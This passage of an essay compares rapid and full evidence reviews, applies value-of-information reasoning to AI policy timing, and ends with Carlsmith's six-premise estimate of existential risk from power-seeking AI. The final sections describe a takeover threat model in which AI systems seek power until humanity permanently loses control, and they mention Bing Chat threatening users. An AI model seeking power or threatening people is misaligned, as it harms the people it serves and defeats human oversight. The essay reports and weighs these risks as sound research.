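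None of the nine rapid reviews led to an opposite conclusion. But the perfect result for Hodgkin's lymphoma was easy to achieve, because the Cochrane team had supplied two of the three studies at the start and the search only had to find one more. The Cochrane review also had "a rapid review" in its title, so the comparison was partly between two rapid methods.

For prostate cancer, the short search worked well and the screeners made most of the mistakes. They rejected between a third and just over half of the relevant trials they saw, a much larger share than the 13 per cent that single screeners missed in the large trial with volunteers. One screener missed four trials on average, and a second would have caught about two of them if the two screeners' mistakes were unrelated. The rapid reviewers were also at some disadvantage because they searched about six months before the Cochrane team's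 final search.

With cash transfers, the search was the main problem. PubMed contained only 7 of the 21 studies, and the short search found all 7. The other 14 were in journals that PubMed does not cover or in the grey literature (reports and working papers published outside journals). Reference lists led to three or four of them. Even a perfect screener would have found only 10 or 11 studies, so a second screener would have helped much less than searching elsewhere. Affengruber and colleagues think a short search of the grey literature would probably have found more.

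The rapid reviewers found a similar share of the studies for both questions, 40 to 60 per cent for prostate cancer and 38 to 48 per cent for cash transfers. But the full reviews overturned none of the three prostate conclusions and two of the three on cash transfers. One likely reason is that the Cochrane team could pool all ten prostate trials, but only 11 of the 21 cash-transfer studies. The cash-transfer studies covered both health and the use of services, in children as well as adults, so missing half of them could leave some outcomes with little evidence. If that is right, a rapid reviewer has to find more studies to say anything useful about a broader question.

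The rapid reviews still saved a lot of time. Affengruber and colleagues assume that an expert can screen 100 abstracts an hour. At that speed, one person would need about 300 hours to read the 30,453 abstracts that the Cochrane team screened on cash transfers. The rapid reviewers typically spent less than 23 hours on screening and reference lists combined. The two inconclusive reviews would not have misled a policymaker but would have helped little with the decision.

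These results may make the rapid reviews look more reliable than they are. The Cochrane authors already knew the full evidence when they considered the reduced version, and they may have been inclined to keep their original conclusions. The researchers also kept the original ratings of how certain the evidence was, even after removing studies. The rapid reviewers only had to list the relevant studies, not extract data or judge quality, so the experiment could not detect mistakes at those stages.

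### Few comparisons from social policy, and few since 2020

Of these comparisons, the cash-transfer review is the closest to social policy. Governments commission quick reviews on social questions, often called "rapid evidence assessments". The 100 papers that Tricco and colleagues collected include assessments of mentoring for offenders and of ways to reduce gang violence. But none of their four comparisons, and none of the nine that Abou-Setta and colleagues found, pairs such an assessment with a full review. The health figures may therefore be too optimistic for policy research. A review of whether privacy impact assessments change what organisations do would probably resemble the cash-transfer review more than the cancer ones, since much of the evidence would be in official reports and in law or management journals.

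Recent comparisons are also scarce. Haby and colleagues' later review, which covers work up to April 2022, included 65 primary studies of methods for faster reviewing, but only six tested a whole package of shortcuts. *Few evaluative studies exist examining rapid review methodology across stages of conduct* classed only 2 of 90 publications as comparisons. Smela, Toumi and colleagues (2024) are among the few to have since added another comparison with Cochrane reviews, in *Assessing the validity of a rapid review against a systematic literature review*.

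### How often two full reviews agree

Speed doesn't cause all of the disagreement between quick and full reviews, because two careful teams can also get different results from the same question. To tell how much harm speed does, you would need to know how often careful teams disagree.

Hamilton, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses*, repeated parts of ten systematic reviews from November 2020. Two information specialists, each with more than 25 years' experience, reran the original database searches. Two other researchers decided which studies were eligible for the first meta-analysis in each review, extracted the data and recalculated the result. All four worked without seeing the original results.

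The searches were hard to repeat. The original reviewers had reported how many records they found for 43 of them. One specialist's count differed from the reported number by more than 10 per cent in 25 of those searches, and the other's did in 21. The two specialists' counts also differed from each other by more than 10 per cent in 14 of 45 searches. Likely reasons included errors in the search commands, limits that the reviewers had not reported and different default settings on the platforms.

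Agreement on which studies to include was better. The replicators disagreed with the original reviewers on 13 of 185 articles (kappa = 0.82). But 19 of the 46 results that both teams extracted from individual studies did not match, even ignoring trivial differences between software packages. Often the original reviewers had not explained which of several results in a paper they would use, or the replicators had to read values off a graph.

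At first, eight of the ten meta-analyses were not fully replicable, meaning that the pooled result or the width of its confidence interval differed by more than 10 per cent. This is a strict test because Hamilton and colleagues measured changes in ratios on the logarithmic scale, where a move from an odds ratio of 0.77 to 0.80 is a change of about 15 per cent. Only one result differed meaningfully, which they defined as a change in direction or statistical significance.

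That one difference was the replication team's mistake, because the study coordinator had not passed on the reason for excluding a study with an unusually long follow-up. After the team corrected its errors, five meta-analyses were still not fully replicable, but none differed meaningfully. In a further check, the researchers removed some unreliable estimates from one meta-analysis, which then lost its statistical significance, and added estimated data to another, which then changed direction. That left two of the ten differing meaningfully.

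The study design also made agreement more likely. Hamilton and colleagues selected reviews with unusually complete reporting and gave the replicators the articles that the original reviewers had assessed in full, so the new meta-analysis could not include a study that the original search had missed. Two teams starting from scratch would probably disagree more often.

An earlier study by Ford and colleagues (2010) is less reassuring. According to Hamilton and colleagues, Ford's team repeated 16 meta-analyses from eight systematic reviews of drugs for irritable bowel syndrome. Six of the reviews had missed a total of 22 eligible trials and wrongly included 35. The team also found 80 errors in data extraction. Correcting these problems changed the pooled result by at least 10 per cent in five meta-analyses and changed whether the result was statistically significant in four.

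A quarter of the results in that study therefore differed meaningfully. By the same definition, the share was zero in a repeat of reviews on hip replacement and under 10 per cent in a much larger study of reviews on side effects. The irritable bowel reviews may have been unusually poor, or the others unusually good. Either way, a decision-maker who waits a year for a full review cannot assume it will be free of the mistakes people worry about in a rapid one.

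### What so few pairs can show

The table lists the main comparisons. "Differed" means a different conclusion or recommendation in the first four rows, and a change in direction or statistical significance in the others.

| Comparison | Cases | Differed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish and NICE drug decisions, published 2006 | 21 | 1 (5%) | 1% to 23% |
| Scottish and NICE drug decisions from 2010 | 19 | 6 (32%) | 15% to 54% |
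| BUPA and NICE on medical procedures | 39 | 4 (10%) | 4% to 24% |
| Technotes and later publications | 6 | 1 (17%) | 3% to 56% |
| Ten full reviews repeated, before corrections | 10 | 1 (10%) | 1% to 40% |
| The same ten, after corrections | 10 | 0 | 0% to 28% |
| Irritable bowel meta-analyses repeated | 16 | 4 (25%) | 10% to 50% |

The intervals for disagreement between a quick and a full review overlap heavily with those for disagreement between repeated full reviews, so speed might add nothing to the ordinary disagreement between reviewers, or it might double it. If two full reviews disagree 5 per cent of the time, and a quick and a full review disagree 10 per cent of the time, a researcher would need about 430 pairs of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

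Adding up the existing comparisons would not produce a large enough sample, because the same cases appear in several collections. Cameron's four topics and the potato-peel dressing, for example, turn up in all three broad reviews by Tricco's, Abou-Setta's and Haby's teams. The rows in the table also measure different things, since a funding decision can change when a price does.

The topics were not a random sample either. A pair exists only if someone considered a question worth answering twice, and most rapid reviews never get a full counterpart. Tricco and colleagues describe a British programme that produced 63 rapid reviews and reported agreement with later systematic reviews for two of them. Two successes picked out by the people who did the work are weak evidence that the other 61 were just as good. The evidence from Trip Database has the same weakness. Its author's teams had published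 more than 10,000 answers to clinical questions, many after less than five hours' work, and the author knew of only one serious problem, but few readers would have redone the research to find others.

The two searches in a pair can also be two years apart, even in the 16 pairs from 2018, and Abou-Setta and colleagues did not check whether the paired reviews covered the same period or even addressed the same question. If the later team reaches a different conclusion because of a new trial, the earlier team may have made no mistake. Timing can also make the two reviews look more alike than they should. Tricco and colleagues warn that the team doing the full review may have used the rapid review to find studies, or the other way round, so both could miss the same studies.

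Many reviewers also say too little about their methods for readers to tell whether a rapid review reached a different conclusion from a full one because of its search, its screening or the reviewers' judgement. Of the 82 rapid reviews whose methods Tricco and colleagues examined, 73 per cent did not report how long the work took, two-thirds did not report whether the team contacted authors for missing information, and 29 per cent did not report how many people, if any, had read the full texts.

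Tricco's team proposed a study in which researchers would plan both the quick and the full review of each question from the start. Haby and colleagues add that such a study should select rapid review teams at random, keep them unaware of the comparison and account for the quality of each review. Affengruber's experiment has some of these features but covers only three questions. A larger version would be expensive, because each added question needs both a full and a quick review.

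## When it pays to wait for a better study

Nobody yet knows how much more often quick reviews go wrong than full ones, but people who commission reviews still have to choose between them. Their choice depends on how much harm a mistake would do, what they would lose by not acting until a full review is done, and whether they could reverse a bad decision.

### What the users of reviews will accept

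Wagner, Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues (2017), in *Trading certainty for speed*, asked people who use evidence reviews how much accuracy they would give up for speed. They described three decisions: whether to pay for an $84,000 course of treatment for a chronic infection, whether to recommend a vaccine against a cancer before any long-term studies existed, and whether new heart drugs were better than older, cheaper ones. In each case, a full review would take 18 months and always be right, while a rapid review would take three months and might be wrong. Respondents chose the highest risk of a wrong answer they would accept, between 0 and 50 per cent.

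The median answer from 325 people was 10 per cent, the same limit that Nussbaumer-Streit's team applied to short literature searches. Half of the answers fell between 5 and 15 per cent. People were a little stricter about the heart drugs, with a median of 6.5 per cent. A few would accept no extra risk, and a few would accept a 50 per cent risk.

Wagner and colleagues chose the 18 months so that waiting would not be a realistic option. The strict answers are therefore hard to explain, because someone who rejected a review that is right 85 per cent of the time would have nothing better by the deadline. Some respondents may have been describing how good a rapid review ought to be in general. The sample wasn't random, and Wagner and colleagues concede that some people may have misunderstood the question. The 10 per cent is probably better evidence of a professional norm than of when waiting becomes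 worthwhile.

Health agencies used 134 (89 per cent) of 150 rapid reviews they had commissioned through a programme run by Australia's Sax Institute, according to *Do policy-makers find commissioned rapid reviews useful?* (Moore, Redman and colleagues, 2018). There was no interview for 11 of the other 16, so the true figure may be higher. Officials most often used the reviews to settle the details of a policy or to set priorities. When they had not used one, they blamed reorganisations or politics, never the review's content.

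"Use", though, included thinking or talking about the findings as well as acting on them. The interviewers came from the programme that had supplied the reviews, so officials may have been reluctant to admit that a review had gone unused. Only 5 of the 338 uses officials described were to justify a position the agency already held, but few officials would volunteer that. Moore and colleagues also could not tell whether the decisions turned out well.

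### What a better study is worth

Health economists use value-of-information analysis to calculate when more evidence is worth having. In *Bayesian Value-of-Information Analysis*, Claxton, Neumann and colleagues (2000) separate two questions. The first is what to do now with the evidence available, and the answer is whatever has the highest expected value, however uncertain it is. The second is whether to pay for more evidence before deciding again. In their view, uncertainty matters only for the second question.

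They applied this to donepezil, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. The main trial lasted 24 weeks, and over that period the drug was not worth its cost. Patients live with the disease for years, so the researchers used a model to estimate the drug's value over a longer period. The model combined the trial's results with records of how the disease progresses and the opinions of 13 clinicians, who expected the drug to work for 78 weeks on average. Over 210 weeks, the expected net benefit was $1,220 per patient if a year in full health is worth $50,000, but the probability that the drug was worth its cost was only 68 per cent. That result would be inconclusive under a conventional significance test, but Claxton and colleagues argue that withholding a drug for that reason deprives patients of some of the benefit they could expect.

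The 24-week trial is a narrow rigorous study, while the 210-week model is closer to an overall answer. The model is harder to check because it relies on 13 people's guesses about how long the effect lasts. But a decision-maker who relied only on the trial would have rejected a drug that was probably worth having.

An invented policy shows how the calculation works. A quick review gives the policy a 60 per cent chance of being good. Over the whole period in which the decision matters, the policy yields 100 units of benefit if it is good and does 80 units of harm if it is bad, while doing nothing yields zero. Acting now is therefore worth:

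0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 80 = 28

With these stakes, acting is better than doing nothing whenever the chance that the policy is good exceeds 44 per cent. The 40 per cent risk here covers everything that could make the policy bad, whereas the 10 per cent that Wagner's respondents would accept was the extra risk from using a rapid review, so the two figures can't be compared directly. Even so, the right tolerance for error changes with the stakes, so 10 per cent cannot suit every decision.

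If someone could reveal for certain whether the policy was good, the decision-maker would avoid a 40 per cent chance of losing 80 units. Perfect information is therefore worth 32 units, and no study can be worth more than that. Suppose a real study gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time, whether the policy is good or bad, and the decision-maker acts only if the result is favourable. The value becomes:

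0.6 × 0.9 × 100 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 80 = 50.8

The study adds 22.8 units if we ignore any delay. It occasionally blocks a good policy, but it stops nine out of ten bad ones.

A study adds nothing if the decision-maker would do the same whatever it found. If the quick review had put the chance at 90 per cent, an unfavourable result would lower it to 50 per cent. The policy would still be worth 10 units, so the decision-maker would go ahead either way.

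### How long is too long

Suppose the study takes a year and the policy has no effect until the study is finished. If the policy's effects are spread evenly over time, we multiply the 50.8 by the share of the window that remains after the study. Waiting a year is then worth 38.1 with a four-year window, which is more than acting now, but 25.4 with a two-year window, which is less.

The break-even point is 45 per cent of the window, which is just under 22 months for a four-year window and just under 11 months for a two-year one. Systematic reviews take 67 weeks on average, or about 15 months, so a full review with this accuracy would be worth waiting for in the four-year window but not in the two-year one.

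The table also includes two options in between, a rougher six-month study that is right 80 per cent of the time and a plan to act at once while the year-long study runs.

| Option | Four-year window | Two-year window |
|---|---|---|
| Act now on the quick review | 28 | 28 |
| Wait six months for a study that is right 80% of the time | 36.4 | 31.2 |
| Wait a year for a study that is right 90% of the time | 38.1 | 25.4 |
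| Act now, study for a year, withdraw the policy after a bad result | 45.1, less 0.42 × the cost of withdrawal | 39.4, less 0.42 × the cost of withdrawal |

If the policy has to wait for a study, the more accurate year-long study is only slightly better than the rougher six-month one over four years, and clearly worse over two. Often nobody knows how long the window is. If two and four years are equally likely, the six-month study is worth 33.8 on average, compared with 31.8 for the year-long study and 28 for acting now. A team unsure of its deadline therefore has some reason to prefer a moderately careful study to acting now or waiting for the most accurate one.

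### Acting while the study runs

*The option value of delay in health technology assessment* (2008) compares three choices for a new treatment: adopt it without a trial, delay it and run a trial, or adopt it while running a trial. If the decision is irreversible, delay is better than adopting without a trial when the information is worth more than the cost of the trial plus the benefit patients miss while they wait. If the decision is reversible, adopting the treatment while running a trial may be best.

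In the example, a policy that starts at once gains 7 units in the first of the four years. The remaining three years are worth 38.1, as before, for a total of 45.1. But there is a 42 per cent chance that the study will give a bad result, and then somebody has to withdraw the policy. If withdrawal loses more than about 17 units, it would have been better to wait. If it loses more than about 41, the study has no value, because even after a bad result, leaving the policy in place for three more years would be expected to do less damage than withdrawing it.

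Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2011), in *Uncertainty, evidence and irrecoverable costs*, worked out how NICE could choose between approving a treatment, approving it while research continues, allowing it only within research, and rejecting it. They show that allowing it only within research can be right even when the treatment looks cost-effective, if approval would commit money that the health service cannot get back, such as spending on equipment and staff training. *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* adds to these the effort of rewriting clinical guidelines and moving patients to another treatment. For a rule on AI, the equivalent would probably be the compliance staff and systems that companies had already paid for.

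The study also has to remain possible after the decision. Doctors are unlikely to consider a randomised trial ethical once everyone is entitled to a drug, and the manufacturer has little reason to pay for one. Claxton and colleagues report that NICE could not credibly threaten to remove a drug just because nobody had done the promised research. Legislators could run into both problems, because a rule that applies to every AI company leaves researchers no unregulated group for comparison, and a rule with supporters is hard to repeal. They could make the rule expire unless renewed, or apply it to only some companies at first, though either would weaken a good rule.

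Some uncertainty goes away without a study. A drug's price may fall, or a better drug may replace it, before the trial results are out. Claxton and colleagues therefore advise checking whether the answer will still matter when it arrives. AI researchers have another reason to consider timing, since better research tools may make the same study quicker later.

### Harm that nobody can undo

So far, withdrawing a bad policy has stopped the harm. Suppose instead that a bad policy does all 80 units of harm as soon as it begins. Acting now is still worth 28. But studying the policy after it has started adds nothing, because withdrawal comes too late. Waiting a year out of four is worth 37.3, so it is now the best option:

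0.54 × 75 − 0.04 × 80 = 37.3

0.54 is the chance that the policy is good and the study supports it, and 0.04 is the chance that the policy is bad and the study supports it.

With a two-year window, waiting is worth only 23.8, so acting now is still better. Irreversibility alone doesn't determine whether to wait, but the size of the harm can, especially if the harm continues after the window closes. If the total harm were 160 units, acting now would be worth −4 and waiting one of the two years would be worth 20.6. With the two-year window, waiting becomes better once the harm exceeds about 92 units.

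People who argue for delay because a policy might do irreversible harm should also consider the permanent damage that delay can do. In their 2011 report, Claxton and colleagues point out that some patients will die or get worse before the research is finished. A policy may also have most of its effect early, perhaps because it shapes a technology before companies have built their products around something else. If half of the effects in the original example came in the first of the four years, waiting that year would be worth 25.4, and acting now would again be the better choice.

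### Answers that go out of date

The example also assumes that the study's answer stays correct until the window closes. *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (2007) tracked 100 reviews of drugs, devices and procedures for signals that they needed updating. A signal could be a change in statistical significance, a change of at least 50 per cent in the size of an effect, or new information about harm. The median time from publication to the first signal was 5.5 years, but 23 per cent of the reviews had a signal within two years, and 7 per cent already had one when they were published.

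If signals appeared at a steady rate, a median of 5.5 years would mean that about 31 per cent of reviews had a signal within three years. Three years is the time left in the four-year example after waiting for the study. Studies of AI systems may go out of date faster because the systems are replaced so often.

Much of this ageing happens before the review is published. 15 per cent of the reviews had a signal within a year of publication, but only 4 per cent had one within a year of the end of their literature search. A rapid reviewer who searches this month and reports next month will miss some older studies but may include a new one that a full review published at the same time missed.

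A signal doesn't mean that the conclusion was wrong. *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results* cites earlier research in which only 3 to 9 per cent of updates to Cochrane reviews changed the results and conclusions. One reason is that there is often little to add. In *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence*, only 60 of 171 reviews had any new trials. The 2007 figures are also for reviews that a journal for clinicians had selected, which may have been in more active fields.

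When new evidence does appear, reviewers are slow to respond. The median time to an update was 35 months, and still 25 months for the 15 reviews where a new trial came out within a year. *Lifecycles of Cochrane Systematic Reviews (2003–2024)* reports that 37 per cent of Cochrane's reviews of treatments and other interventions had at least one update, after a median of 57 months. Some of the others are too recent to need one. Still, a policymaker with a four-year window should not count on the reviewers to say when their answer has changed.

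### The dispute over evidence in AI policy

Researchers disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it regulates AI. When California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on the safety of advanced AI models in 2024, he said the state's approach had to be based on empirical evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that such demands can prevent the evidence from ever appearing.

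Their first reason is that the existing evidence is a biased sample. Developers decide what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant had threatened users in 2023. Researchers also study what they can measure, and some harms have no track record until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before it was destroyed on its tenth launch. A government that acts only on the evidence it already has will tend to keep neglecting the same kinds of risk.

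Casper and colleagues add that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They quote a doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and compare this with similar statements about AI. This history is a good reason to ask who is calling for delay, but it doesn't show that the call is mistaken in a particular case. Casper and colleagues also caution against treating everyone who calls for delay as one group.

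The most useful part of their argument is the distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning a use. Process regulation governs how they work, for example by requiring them to register large models or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence can justify postponing substantive rules. But they argue that the same lack is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 goals for process regulation. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union fully met nine, while the United States and the United Kingdom each met one.

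In the two-year example, suppose a reporting duty let researchers finish the 90-per-cent study in six months instead of a year. The value of waiting would rise from 25.4 to 38.1, about 10 units more than the value of acting at once. The duty would therefore be worth at most about 10 units for that one decision, though the same reports might inform other decisions.

But the duty is useless if nobody has time to read the reports, or if no plausible report would change the decision. Casper and colleagues also dismiss the burden too quickly. They call the risk of unnecessary paperwork negligible compared with all the large-scale risks from AI, but they should compare it only with the part of those risks that registration would remove. Their better answer is that leading developers have already publicly committed to the most demanding items, such as risk assessments. They also explain that voluntary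 reporting falls short because lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers that an opponent could later use in court.

The case for evidence-based policy is closer to this than the dispute suggests. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025) says that policy should help to generate evidence as well as follow it, and that policymakers should respond to expert disagreement about a risk by speeding up research. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with that paper, counts predictions and modelling as evidence alongside harms that have already occurred. Even the earlier version of the case, which Casper and colleagues criticise, asked for a high standard of evidence only where a policy was "highly committal", which in the example means expensive to withdraw.

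Both groups could therefore support a reporting duty now and ask for more proof before a ban. They still disagree about who should act first. Casper and colleagues want legal requirements, and complain that the earlier version called for registries and incident reports without giving regulators a specific role. They also object that five of its 17 authors had ties to AI companies that the article did not disclose. Readers should have known about those ties, although they don't make the argument wrong.

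In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) argues that AI has no established process for reaching scientific agreement on policy, and that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, should create one. His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has produced six main reports in 37 years. At that pace, the four-year window would close before the first report came out. Bommasani concedes that evidence and consensus often emerge slowly, but the climate panel doesn't wait until everyone agrees. It rates uncertain findings on a standard scale of likelihood and records dissent. A similar AI panel could publish a 60 per cent estimate, with its reasons, long before the question was settled.

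A middle position is to act on the best available evidence, state the uncertainties, monitor what happens and revise the rules. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends this approach and calls it "adaptive governance". It is the fourth option in the table, so it works well when a rule is easy to withdraw and withdrawing it stops the harm, and badly otherwise.

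### Whether enough is known to act

Some advocates think the time for general research has largely passed. *An Activist View of AI Governance*, an overview of a series of posts that began partly as a fundraiser for the author's organisation, estimates that there are three AI governance researchers for every advocate, and calls this ratio backwards. It argues that building a new field took some abstract research, but that this work is mostly done and good ideas don't become law unless people push for them.

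Value-of-information analysis supports this up to a point. If advocates would push for the same whistleblower protection whatever the next study found, the study can't improve their choice. A good policy also has no value unless it is adopted. If the policy in the example had only a 10 per cent chance of adoption, it would be worth 2.8 units. Advocates who doubled that chance would add another 2.8 units, while researchers who finished the 90-per-cent study instantly would add only 2.3.

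But once the study exists, doubling the chance of adoption adds 5.1 units, because the advocates are pushing for a policy that is much more likely to be good. Research and advocacy each make the other more valuable, which weakens any case for putting everything into one of them. The three-to-one ratio is also one person's estimate, and it doesn't measure how much the next researcher or advocate would achieve. The author complains that most governance research is too abstract to help in politics, but that may be a reason to do more specific research, such as costing a proposal or testing its wording.

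Moving people into advocacy could also change the evidence that governments receive. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), an analysis of the evidence in public comments to US regulators, distinguishes "issue advocates", who use evidence to narrow the options towards a policy they favour, from "honest brokers", who use it to widen them. Regulators need honest brokers, particularly when the advocates on the other side work for the companies.

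Advocates have least to gain from more research when they already have good reason to think a policy is beneficial. If the true chance of benefit is 40 per cent instead of 60, the policy in the example has an expected value of −8, and doubling its chance of adoption doubles the expected damage. There is probably ample reason to think modest measures such as whistleblower protection are beneficial. Advocates would need a much better estimate to justify a rule that permanently changed who could build advanced AI.

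## How researchers build an overall answer about AI

Whether a rule on advanced AI would do more good than harm depends on questions that no experiment can settle yet, such as when very capable AI will arrive and how hard it will be to control. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance at Open Philanthropy (a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving), has encouraged researchers to address such questions in long reports called worldview investigations. Each report gives a tentative, quantified answer to one fundamental question.

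His main advice is that researchers should be bold and aim for a bottom-line number, even though parts of it will have little support and later work will change it. They split the question into the parts that matter most, define each part clearly enough to estimate it, and look for any evidence that bears on it. They show people rough drafts early. They drop any line of inquiry that is unlikely to change the approximate answer, even if they could greatly improve that work.

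### Writing the answer first

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes his own version of this work in *Learning By Writing*. He picks a claim that would be important if true and reads the one to three most prominent pieces on each side. Then he writes down a bold answer and defends it, long before he feels qualified to have one. He lists the weaknesses in his case, reads about whichever is most likely to change his mind, and revises the answer or argues the opposite. After many rounds, he asks other people to find the faults he has missed.

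He used this process to study whether life has got steadily better throughout history. His first draft said that it had, partly because hunter-gatherers were very violent. He then tried arguing that hunter-gatherers had got some important things right and that farming had ruined them. He now thinks both answers were wrong. Writing early still saved him some reading, because he could see that checking one more chart of the last few centuries would matter less than learning about life before farming.

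Karnofsky changes the question whenever he finds he can't defend his answer, while systematic reviewers work in almost the opposite order, starting from a fixed protocol.

In *The Wicked Problem Experience*, Karnofsky describes trying to explain GiveWell's first recommendations in 2007. He wanted to write that GiveWell had found the charity that saved the most lives per dollar, but it hadn't. The cautious version was that GiveWell had emailed 107 organisations, heard back from 59 and liked one of them best, which seemed too weak to publish. He then considered saying that the top charities were the ones with "verifiable, demonstrated" impact. To support this, he set out to check the websites of the 48 charities that had not taken part, which he expected to take eight hours. He recalls being 60 per cent done about three weeks later. He now thinks he should have reworded the claim so that it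 didn't need the check.

Rewording a claim can save weeks of work, but readers see only the final version and can't tell how many earlier ones failed. Medical researchers who choose their main outcome after seeing the data can similarly make a chance result look like a real effect, which is one reason studies have protocols that set the main outcome in advance. The risk is smaller when an author presents the answer as a judgement, but it would still help readers to know what the author believed at the start.

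The process is not reliably quick either. GiveWell planned to publish recommendations for five causes by Thanksgiving 2007, but it published the first on 6 December and the last in about May the following year. When an early deadline arrives, Karnofsky uses it to set a better one. The digital-rights group responding to the European Commission could not move its deadline, so it would have to narrow the question to fit the time.

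### How many hours a critic would need

Health reviewers can judge a review's quality with a checklist such as AMSTAR, but a question like Karnofsky's has no established standard. Karnofsky, in *Useful Vices for Wicked Problems*, suggests asking how many hours a critic would need to show that the conclusion is well off in a particular direction, or much less robust than the author claimed. He counts the hours in three ways:

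- A-hardness is the least time that anyone in the world would need.
- B-hardness is the least time for anyone who is fairly easy to reach, including people who know the subject very well.
- C-hardness is the least time for a reasonably smart outsider looking for flaws alone.

High A-hardness is the most difficult to achieve, because a specialist may already know of a fatal flaw. Karnofsky recalls that GiveWell became much better at keeping donors once its staff could get through an hour of questions and show that improving any answer would take perhaps 10 to 100 hours of work. He thinks GiveWell's C-hardness was at least 10 hours at that point, and guesses that its A-hardness later passed 100 hours.

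Karnofsky usually aims for the least rigour that would still make a piece the best available answer to its question, though he will do more if the extra work is quick. This can require very little rigour when nobody else has tried to answer the question. He calls GiveWell's 2007 recommendations "pretty bad", and a few years later none of the original top charities were still on the list.

The test also has a weakness that matters for AI. A critic may need a thousand hours to refute a claim because the author did careful work, or because nobody can check it. A forecast for 2070, for example, could be almost impossible to refute for decades even if it is poor. But a critic can still show that the author was overconfident, even when the subject is vague.

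### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) gives an overall answer whose parts readers can examine separately. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy's worldview investigations project, but the views are his own. He estimates the chance that, by 2070, people will lose control of AI systems and those systems will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity.

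Carlsmith considers AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could do with power over people. He divides the argument about these systems into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true. The last two columns show how the overall probability would change if one premise's probability were ten percentage points lower or higher.

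| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Total if 10 points lower | Total if 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| 4. Some seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
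| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 4.6% | 5.4% (at 100%) |

He multiplies the six numbers:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

So the chance is about 5 per cent. Carlsmith would add a point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises.

Some of the numbers have more support than others. Carlsmith bases the first on other Open Philanthropy reports and expert opinion. For the third, he weighs the difficulty of controlling a trained system's goals against the chance that ordinary testing would expose the problem before anyone used the system. He says he has not thought much about the sixth.

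Changing one premise by ten points moves the total by at most 1.3 points. The change has more effect on smaller probabilities, because ten points is a quarter of 40 per cent but only an eighth of 80 per cent. The effects multiply when several numbers are wrong in the same direction. If the first five premises all rise by ten points, the total becomes 12 per cent, and if they all fall by ten, it becomes 1.8 per cent. Such errors could easily occur together, since a generally pessimistic author might set every number a little too high.

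In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent without giving new numbers for the premises. Adding about eight percentage points to each of the first five premises would produce this increase. Even in the original report, his estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. When he used low and high values for the premises, the overall estimate ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent. To show that he was overconfident, a critic would have to make a good case for a number outside that range.

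### Twelve reviewers and 21 forecasters

Open Philanthropy invited reviews of the draft, and *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) collects twelve of them, including two added later. The reviewers' overall estimates ranged from 0.00002 per cent to more than 77 per cent, with a median of about 3 per cent. Without the two highest and two lowest, the estimates still ranged from 0.4 to 30 per cent.

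The company Good Judgment later put the same premises to 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports their median estimates. The table compares these with Carlsmith's estimates and those of six reviewers, all in per cent.

| | 1. Feasible | 2. Incentives | 3. Hard to make safe | 4. $1 trillion damage | 5. Loss of power | 6. Catastrophe | Overall |
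|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| David Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | none given | 2 |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Eli Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |
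| Superforecasters (median) | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |

Wallace and the software engineer both arrive at 2 per cent for nearly opposite reasons, which a survey of only their overall estimates would miss. Wallace doubts that anyone will build such systems by 2070 but thinks unsafe ones would probably do enormous damage if people used them. The engineer expects the systems to exist and to be hard to make safe, but thinks people would respond to early accidents in time. If someone built such a system tomorrow and neither changed their other estimates, Wallace's overall estimate would rise to about 17 per cent and the engineer's to only 2.5 per cent.

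The superforecasters assign higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises and much lower ones to the last three. The biggest gap is on the fifth, where their median is an eighth of his estimate. They mostly disagree with him about whether people would regain control after a disaster, so more research on when AI will arrive would do little to bring their estimates closer to his.

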